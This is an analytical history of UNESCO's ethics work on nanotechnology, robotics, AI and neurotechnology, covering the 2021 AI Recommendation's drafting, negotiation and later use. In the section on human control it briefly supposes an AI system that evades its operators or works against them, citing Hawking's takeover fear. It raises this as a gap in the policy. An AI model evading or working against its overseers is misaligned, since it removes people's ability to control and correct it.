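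If the group did exist, it had lapsed by the last week of May 2013, when COMEST and Slovakia's national commission for UNESCO held a workshop in Bratislava. Speakers there urged UNESCO to set up an expert group to seek consensus between developed and developing countries. One of them, Ali Beitollahi of Iran's nanotechnology council, pointed out that countries were already agreeing on technical standards for nanotechnology products through the International Organization for Standardization. He thought they could take first steps on ethics in the same way, even before they knew what to forbid. Iran had a network of researchers and philosophers working on the subject, and a voluntary label for products made with nanotechnology.

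The scientific gap that had worried COMEST in 2006 remained. Pedro Alvarez, an engineer at Rice University, told the workshop that fewer than 4,000 of some 300,000 recent papers on nanotechnology, or just over 1 percent, dealt with environmental health and safety. He thought early reports had exaggerated the danger of short, heavy exposure. Scientists still knew little about the effects of low exposure over many years, the kind of risk at issue in COMEST's comparison with asbestos.

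Crowley answered that COMEST could in principle set up a working group, but only with outside support, because UNESCO had lost its American funding. The United States, which had supplied about 22 percent of the regular budget, stopped paying its dues in 2011 after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. It did not formally leave until the end of 2018, though people sometimes called the funding cut a withdrawal.

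The funding cut explains Crowley's answer in 2013, but not the earlier inaction. COMEST had complained about the lack of action three years before the cut. The General Conference that was supposed to endorse the Arab declaration was the same session that admitted Palestine, so the drafting should have been finished by then. A better explanation for the early years is that no government had asked for the work and no official was responsible for following it up.

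Nanotechnology stayed on UNESCO's agenda as a practical tool. On 31 May, also in Bratislava, UNESCO and the UN's industrial development agency began cooperating on nanotechnology for clean water in developing countries, at a session that COMEST helped organise. IISD (2013) reported that participants wanted attention to toxicity and the needs of local communities. Ethicists can assess a single application like this more concretely than the whole field.

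### The European code of conduct

The European Commission's code of conduct for nanotechnology research is a useful comparison because the Commission had far more money than COMEST and a direct relationship with governments and research funders. It issued the code in February 2008, after a public consultation. Silicon Semiconductor's *European Commission adopts code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* lists the code's seven principles: meaning (research should be comprehensible to the public and serve its well-being), sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. The Commission told researchers to follow the precautionary principle by anticipating harm and taking proportionate precautions, whereas COMEST had asked for a study of the principle.

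The code was also clearer about who should act. Governments were to use it in their nanotechnology strategies and encourage research funders, employers, researchers and civil society groups to adopt it. It carried no sanctions, but the Commission planned to monitor uptake and revise the text every two years.

By October 2011, when the Polish Academy of Sciences held a conference on the code in Warsaw, few countries had done much with it. CORDIS records what experts from the member states reported:

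- In Germany the code played little part in the debate, and the government's action plan for nanotechnology did not mention it.
- In Sweden four ministries had nanotechnology on their agendas, but none made the code a priority.
- A Czech bioethicist searched his country's publications and several international databases, and found one conference presentation that referred to it.
- Finland's innovation agency required applicants for funding to take note of the code, but did not follow this up.
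- Hungary had translated it almost at once, and active researchers there were said to know it well.

These are the impressions of individual experts, and the Hungarian one may be generous, but most of them agree. Participants supported the principles but complained that the language was unclear, that the code was too complex and that they were unsure whom it was for. The last complaint is surprising because the code names so many addressees. It suggests that a long list can lead each addressee to assume the work is somebody else's.

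The European Commission was richer and its text more specific, but that text also had little effect in its first three years. This weakens the idea that COMEST failed mainly because of loose wording or a small budget. The Commission did have the advantage of having planned to check its text's effect, so by 2011 it had evidence of what was wrong.

Binding law achieved more on toxicity than either text did. By the time of the Warsaw conference, EU cosmetics rules defined nanomaterials and required a safety assessment and labelling. The European Parliament still disagreed with the Commission over whether existing law covered the risks of nanomaterials in general.

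Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, gave the Warsaw conference a different reason for the code's limited use in Britain. He said nanotechnology was ceasing to be a useful category there, because its materials and processes were so varied that people preferred to judge them case by case. British research councils were instead putting many of the code's ideas into a broader policy of "responsible innovation". Others at the conference also wanted to extend the code to research in general. If Jones was right, people lost interest in the ethics of nanotechnology partly because they stopped thinking of nanotechnology as a single field, as Schummer's remarks about its definition might have suggested they would.

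### From converging technologies to robots

In November 2008, COMEST members also suggested that the next stage of the nanotechnology work should cover converging technologies, the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. A practical reason, according to the status review, was that scientific associations write and enforce codes of ethics for their own disciplines, and those codes might become obsolete once the important work took place between disciplines.

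Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with weapons and war, brought military robots into this discussion. Its president has a seat on COMEST by right, and John Finney, a physicist at University College London, deputised for the president from 2012 to 2017. Finney raised the subject at COMEST's 2012 meeting, and a two-day workshop followed in Birmingham in March 2013, which British Pugwash's *Report of a Workshop* describes. According to British Pugwash's *The ethics of developing technologies*, COMEST heard the results in Bratislava that May and agreed to consider adding the subject to its work programme. Two people from the workshop then spoke at a joint session on the "Ethics of Converging Technologies".

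British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* credits a Pugwash initiative with starting the commission's work on robots. Pugwash has an interest in claiming this credit, but the dates support the claim. COMEST (2017) presents the robotics report as building on the commission's earlier thinking about robotics, nanotechnologies and converging technologies. The two accounts are compatible, because Pugwash suggested the subject and the nanotechnology work had led COMEST to a wider discussion where it fit.

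COMEST appointed a working group in September 2015 to draft the report. The group met in Paris in May 2016 and in Quebec a year later. In June 2017 it sent its draft to the rest of the commission and to the International Bioethics Committee for comment, and COMEST adopted the report on 14 September.

### The robotics report

The report's central distinction is between deterministic robots, whose programs determine their behaviour, and cognitive robots, which learn from experience, so nobody can fully predict what they will do. COMEST used the distinction to propose who should be responsible for a robot's actions and how to regulate them.

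| How the decision comes about | Who is responsible | Means of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic robot applies strict criteria set in advance | The manufacturer | Standards and law |
| A cognitive robot chooses among options within a set policy | Designer, manufacturer, seller and user | Codes of practice and the precautionary principle |
| Human and machine decide together, and the human can take over where death or serious harm is possible | Humans | Moral judgement |

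The scheme clearly improves on the 2007 recommendations, most of which named no responsible party. It is weakest for cognitive robots, which are the new problem. Listing four parties does not solve the problem COMEST itself warned about, that if everyone shares responsibility, nobody is really responsible. COMEST also required traceability, which means being able to establish why a robot acted as it did. This would help to divide the blame, but COMEST conceded that it is very hard to achieve in machines that learn.

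COMEST's advice on precaution also became more practical after 2007. It recommended introducing new robots first on a small scale and under close observation, studying how they change people's behaviour and values, and using the results to alter designs and inform regulators. A government can follow this procedure without knowing the risks beforehand. The 2007 nanotechnology text had no comparable procedure.

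Other parts of the report closely resemble the earlier work. COMEST warned of a "robotics divide" between rich and poor countries, as it had of a nano-divide, and again asked for public debate and ethics courses. It also wanted professions from electronics to medicine and psychology to make their codes of ethics consistent with one another when revising them, which addresses the problem it had noticed in 2009. The ethical framework, however, draws more on bioethics. Its seven values and principles are human dignity, autonomy, privacy, avoiding harm, responsibility, beneficence and justice. Four of them are the standard principles of medical ethics, which ten Have criticised in 2007.

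COMEST was much firmer on weapons than it had been on nanoparticles. Finney (2019) explains that it found a strong moral principle against armed robots killing human beings, and asked states to reconsider their use of armed drones, as they had done with anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. It objected to autonomous weapons legally, because they cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate, as international humanitarian law requires, and morally, because no one may give a machine the authority to kill.

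Accounts of the resulting recommendation differ slightly. British Pugwash reports a call for "the complete prohibition of the development and use" of autonomous weapons, while Finney says the overall recommendation was to retain human control over weapons and the use of force. The two are nearly equivalent for fully autonomous weapons, which lack human control by definition, but they differ for a system that selects targets for an operator to approve within seconds. A ban on autonomous weapons might not cover such a system, and whether a human-control rule allowed it would depend on how much control the rule required.

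The robotics report also found a use inside UNESCO, because COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) builds on it.

### The climate declaration

In November 2017, two months after COMEST adopted the robotics report, UNESCO's member states adopted the Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change. COMEST had studied the subject for years and written several reports that led up to the declaration, one of which it was finishing in Quebec in October 2014. In 2015 the General Conference asked for a draft declaration. The Director-General appointed a separate group of experts to write it, and governments then negotiated the text.

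The Declaration includes the precautionary principle, which COMEST had stopped short of applying to nanomaterials in 2007. The principle was easier to agree on for the climate because almost every state had already accepted similar wording in the 1992 UN climate convention.

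## From the 2019 AI study to the AI Recommendation and its use

In August 2018 UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The commission set up an extended working group, which finished the study on 26 February 2019. Eleven of the group's fifteen members belonged to COMEST, including Finney, who had raised the subject of military robots in 2012. The others were a UNESCO official and three outsiders: a data and human rights researcher from the institute Data & Society, a programme officer from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and an AI professor at University College London.

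COMEST had started its nanotechnology work without a mandate from any state body, but UNESCO's Director-General requested the AI study, and the member states took it up within weeks. *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019), a UNESCO release of 6 March published in UP' Magazine, announced that the study recommended a standard-setting instrument and would go to the Executive Board in April.

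### COMEST's study of February 2019

COMEST organised the study around UNESCO's fields of education, science, culture and communication. It expected AI to affect these most directly because AI carries out cognitive tasks. The study also has sections on peace, gender equality and Africa. Some of its questions are specific to UNESCO's fields, such as whether science still explains anything when its results come from a system nobody can interpret, or who owns and gets paid for art a machine helped to make.

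COMEST devotes one sentence to existential risk, mentioning that public thinkers such as Stephen Hawking feared AI might threaten humanity's existence by taking control of many aspects of daily life and society. It does not assess the argument, whereas UNESCO's 2006 brochure had given reasons for dismissing grey goo as a distraction.

COMEST proposed twelve principles: human rights, inclusiveness, flourishing, autonomy, explainability, transparency, awareness and literacy, responsibility, accountability, democracy, good governance and sustainability. Several are narrower than their names suggest. Transparency concerns the data used to train a system, while explainability concerns insight into how the system works. Under good governance, COMEST wanted governments to report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security.

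COMEST favoured a Recommendation over a Declaration, although the International Bioethics Committee's reasons for preferring a Declaration in 2003 applied to AI as well. So many organisations had already issued declarations on AI that one more would have added little. Declarations also risk stopping at abstract principles, which are easy to accept because nobody has yet worked out what follows from them. A Recommendation could include specific policies, and states would report on what they had done.

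The best of these arguments for a Recommendation is that countries are asked to report on it. A Recommendation can be as abstract as a Declaration, but a request for a report gives officials in each country a reason to reread the text. The nanotechnology recommendations had no such reporting process.

### The earlier work that UNESCO cited

COMEST said it based the study on its 2017 robotics report and its work on the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that collect and exchange data. The Director-General presented the study to the member states as part of a longer UNESCO paper, titled *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019) in its Spanish edition. As evidence of UNESCO's experience, the paper cites the three bioethics Declarations, the 2017 climate declaration and the 2017 Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers. It also cites the bioethics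 committee's report on big data and health.

The 2007 nanotechnology recommendations are not on the list or in the preamble to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which cites the 2005 bioethics Declaration and both 2017 texts. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a background paper for the drafters, traces COMEST's interest in new technologies to its first session in Oslo in 1999 and then moves directly to robotics and AI.

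The nanotechnology recommendations were expert advice rather than texts that states had adopted, which may explain why officials did not cite them. But the robotics report was expert advice too. The Director-General's paper opens by calling AI a central subject of the age of converging technologies. COMEST's members had proposed converging technologies in 2008 as the next stage of the nanotechnology work, but the phrase was in wide use by 2019, so it is weak evidence that the paper drew on that work.

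### Drafting by experts, 2019 to 2020

The Executive Board discussed the study in spring 2019 and agreed that a Recommendation was timely. Many members liked the reporting mechanism, which they thought would help countries share good practice. They also asked for enough face-to-face consultations between governments and, to avoid duplication, for a report on what other organisations were doing. In November 2019 the General Conference adopted 40 C/Resolution 37, telling the Director-General to bring a draft to its next session, two years later.

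In March 2020 Azoulay appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG), 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. The pandemic had just begun, so they worked online from the end of March to early May. They produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May. The group revised it after a public consultation from June to August, and UNESCO sent the result to governments in September.

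The experts wrote first, as they had on nanotechnology, but this time both the public and governments saw a draft while it could still be changed. Funding was also easier to obtain than it had been for COMEST's nanotechnology working group. Japan paid for the preparatory work and the second round of negotiations, and the Netherlands and Kuwait supported the first round.

### Negotiation by governments, 2021

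Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, sent written comments. Government experts then met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 member states took part, and the United States attended as a non-member observer.

The April session covered only a small part of the text, so 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours between the two sessions working on over 300 amendments. They finished on time because the chairperson had persuaded them to discuss only amendments that were important to a country and concerned the substance, and because many delegations dropped proposals that nobody else supported. Only about a third of the member states took part in this most detailed stage of work on a text that UNESCO presents as universal.

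Several of the disputes concerned how much the text would demand:

- Singapore warned that a general call to share code or datasets, where a system seriously threatened human rights, could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The provision stayed in.
- Japan did not want to close the discussion of legal personality for AI systems. The others kept the statement that AI systems should not have it.
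- Iran and Russia tried to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, and failed.
- Russia argued that the section on monitoring was premature and put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Other states replied that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States", a phrase they had already added.
- Some states objected to calling access to information a right, because it went beyond the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The negotiators removed the word there but kept it for privacy.

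The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. Two days later, Azoulay told journalists that many people had thought it hard or impossible to find common ground among 193 states, and she called the result an "important victory for multilateralism" (Global Issues, *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, 2021).

### What the Recommendation asks of states

The Recommendation has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. It keeps most of COMEST's twelve principles in some form and adds proportionality, safety and privacy. It no longer lists democracy as a separate principle, and it omits the regular reports on policing and intelligence. Instead, states that buy AI systems for law enforcement, welfare or the courts should have oversight authorities monitor the systems' social and economic effects.

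The main practical tool is the ethical impact assessment. Before a public authority uses an AI system, it should work out how the system could affect human rights, workers, the environment and vulnerable groups, and how to prevent harm. Developers should broadly test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. The assessment should include outside review and be open to the public "where appropriate", and monitoring should continue once the system is in use.

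Governments should also ask whether using AI is appropriate at all, and prohibit uses that would violate human rights. This provision addresses ten Have's complaint about ethicists who take a technology as given, but it applies to individual AI systems, not to AI research as a whole.

Some of the Recommendation's demands are quite firm. AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The section on the environment says that if nobody can show that an application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards justify its use, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". This is therefore not a general rule for AI, but it goes further than COMEST's nanotechnology recommendations.

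The Recommendation does much better than the 2007 text by the standard of the Quebec commission, which named who should act, how and by when. Nearly every provision is addressed to someone, usually the member states and sometimes companies, and the Recommendation also includes a method for impact assessment. It still sets no deadlines, and it recommends that states invest in research on AI ethics without suggesting how much. COMEST's proposal for nanotechnology had a similar problem because it specified only a "certain percentage", but the Recommendation doesn't mention a percentage at all.

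The AI Recommendation's section on monitoring calls for states to evaluate their own policies "credibly and transparently" but sets no interval for reports to UNESCO. Periodic reporting comes from UNESCO's general practice for Recommendations, under which states report about every four years, according to its background paper for the drafters.

### Human control

In the Director-General's 2019 paper, UNESCO held that AI used in peace and security should never escape human control. The adopted text is more permissive. People may cede control to AI systems "in limited contexts", but the decision to do so remains theirs, and an AI system can never take over their ultimate responsibility. A person or existing legal entity must always be answerable for what the system does.

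The Recommendation has two rules for the gravest decisions, and they do not quite match. One requires "final human determination" where a decision may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. Under the other, life and death decisions should not go to AI systems "as a rule", which allows exceptions. A government that wanted a missile defence system to fire without waiting for an operator could cite the second rule, and its critics could cite the first. The Recommendation is clearer on medicine, where humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

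Both rules assume that people hand over control and can take it back. They do not deal with a system that evades its operators or works against them, which is closer to what Hawking feared. The drafters' long-term concern is that AI could challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency". This concern is about how humans understand themselves, and a state could follow all the advice on it without being better prepared to keep control of a very capable system.

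### The objection that the text is not binding

The main criticism of the Recommendation is that it is not binding. States agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that is not in UNESCO's standard definition of a Recommendation. Governments and companies that ignore it face no penalty.

UNESCO's reply, given before the drafting began, is that a non-binding text is more flexible and better suited to complex ethical questions. It also expects Recommendations to influence national laws, which are binding. Another argument comes from the negotiations. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, but a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding and every country's laws would be respected anyway. In a treaty, states might well have insisted on such exceptions throughout.

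This is a good defence of the wording, but it doesn't show that the wording has any effect. For a non-binding text, that evidence has to come from what governments do with it. In nanotechnology, the EU's binding rules on cosmetics achieved more than the European Commission's voluntary code.

### Use of the Recommendation up to 2026

UNESCO has put much of its effort into the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a tool for checking whether a country has the laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to apply the Recommendation. Member states had asked for it because countries were at different stages. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, together with a tool for ethical impact assessments.

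Chile was the first country to finish its assessment. A Chilean consulting firm hired by UNESCO did the work with a government ministry in under a year, according to the website Indice Latam. The same site reported that about 50 countries, including 14 in Latin America, were working with the method. That count includes countries that had not completed their assessments, since the reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were still to come.

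Later reports included those on Cambodia and Laos. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) summarises the Cambodian report, which found work under way on data protection, cybersecurity and AI ethics guidelines, but no finished national AI strategy and some fragmentation between institutions. Laos launched its report at a workshop on 27 January 2026 (UNESCO, 2026). Its government announced that its national AI strategy would draw on the findings, and its technology minister called the assessment "our strategic compass" (AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*). In May 2026, UNESCO's Almaty office and Kazakhstan's national commission for UNESCO launched an assessment in Kazakhstan (AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026).

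This is far more activity than the nanotechnology recommendations produced, and the Cambodian report shows that an assessment can identify real gaps. But it is limited evidence of effects, because an assessment describes the conditions in a country before it acts. Laos has promised to use the findings, but it might have written an AI strategy anyway.

The assessments are also not independent of the governments they concern. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's report with the country's AI agency. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the report praised the country's strong legal structures and described it as a regional leader on readiness indicators. That may be accurate, but the agency had an obvious interest in a favorable finding.

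State reports have a similar weakness, because each government describes its own measures. On a four-year cycle, the first reports would have been due around the end of 2025. They can show that a country has passed a law or set up a committee. To find out whether the Recommendation had an effect, an independent evaluator would have to compare countries that used UNESCO's tools with similar countries that did not, and check whether public authorities had changed or abandoned any AI systems as a result.

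Even that comparison would be difficult, because other organisations give much the same help. The United Nations Development Programme had completed its own AI assessment in 26 countries by July 2026, with 10 more under way (UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026)). UNESCO's Executive Board had asked it in 2019 to avoid such duplication. Answering two UN questionnaires on AI readiness may burden a small ministry more than it helps.

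### Neurotechnology and the American withdrawal

UNESCO used almost the same procedure for neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that measure or alter nervous system activity. The AI Recommendation had already asked states to consider brain-computer interfaces. The International Bioethics Committee, rather than COMEST, wrote the preparatory report in 2021. The General Conference ordered a Recommendation in November 2023, a new group of 24 experts drafted it in 2024, and governments negotiated the text in May 2025 after a public consultation.

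UNESCO's member states approved the recommendation on neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025, and it was due to take effect on 12 November. In an announcement reposted as Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), UNESCO called it the first global framework on the subject and linked it closely to the work on AI. UNESCO said the process began in 2019, when few people outside medicine and research used neurotechnology devices. It was therefore acting fairly early, as ten Have had wanted it to do with nanotechnology, but this time it produced a text that its member states formally approved.

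The United States was not a UNESCO member during the AI negotiations and rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. It objected to the admission of Palestine, to what it regarded as divisive social and cultural causes, and to UNESCO's attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The AI Recommendation asks states to align their AI laws with those goals.

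The financial damage should be smaller than in 2011. Azoulay put the American contribution at 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget and said the organisation had prepared for the loss. The larger problem for the AI Recommendation is that many of the leading AI companies are American. They can still follow the text, which addresses companies as well as states, but from January 2027 UNESCO can no longer ask their government, as a member state, to report on what it has done.
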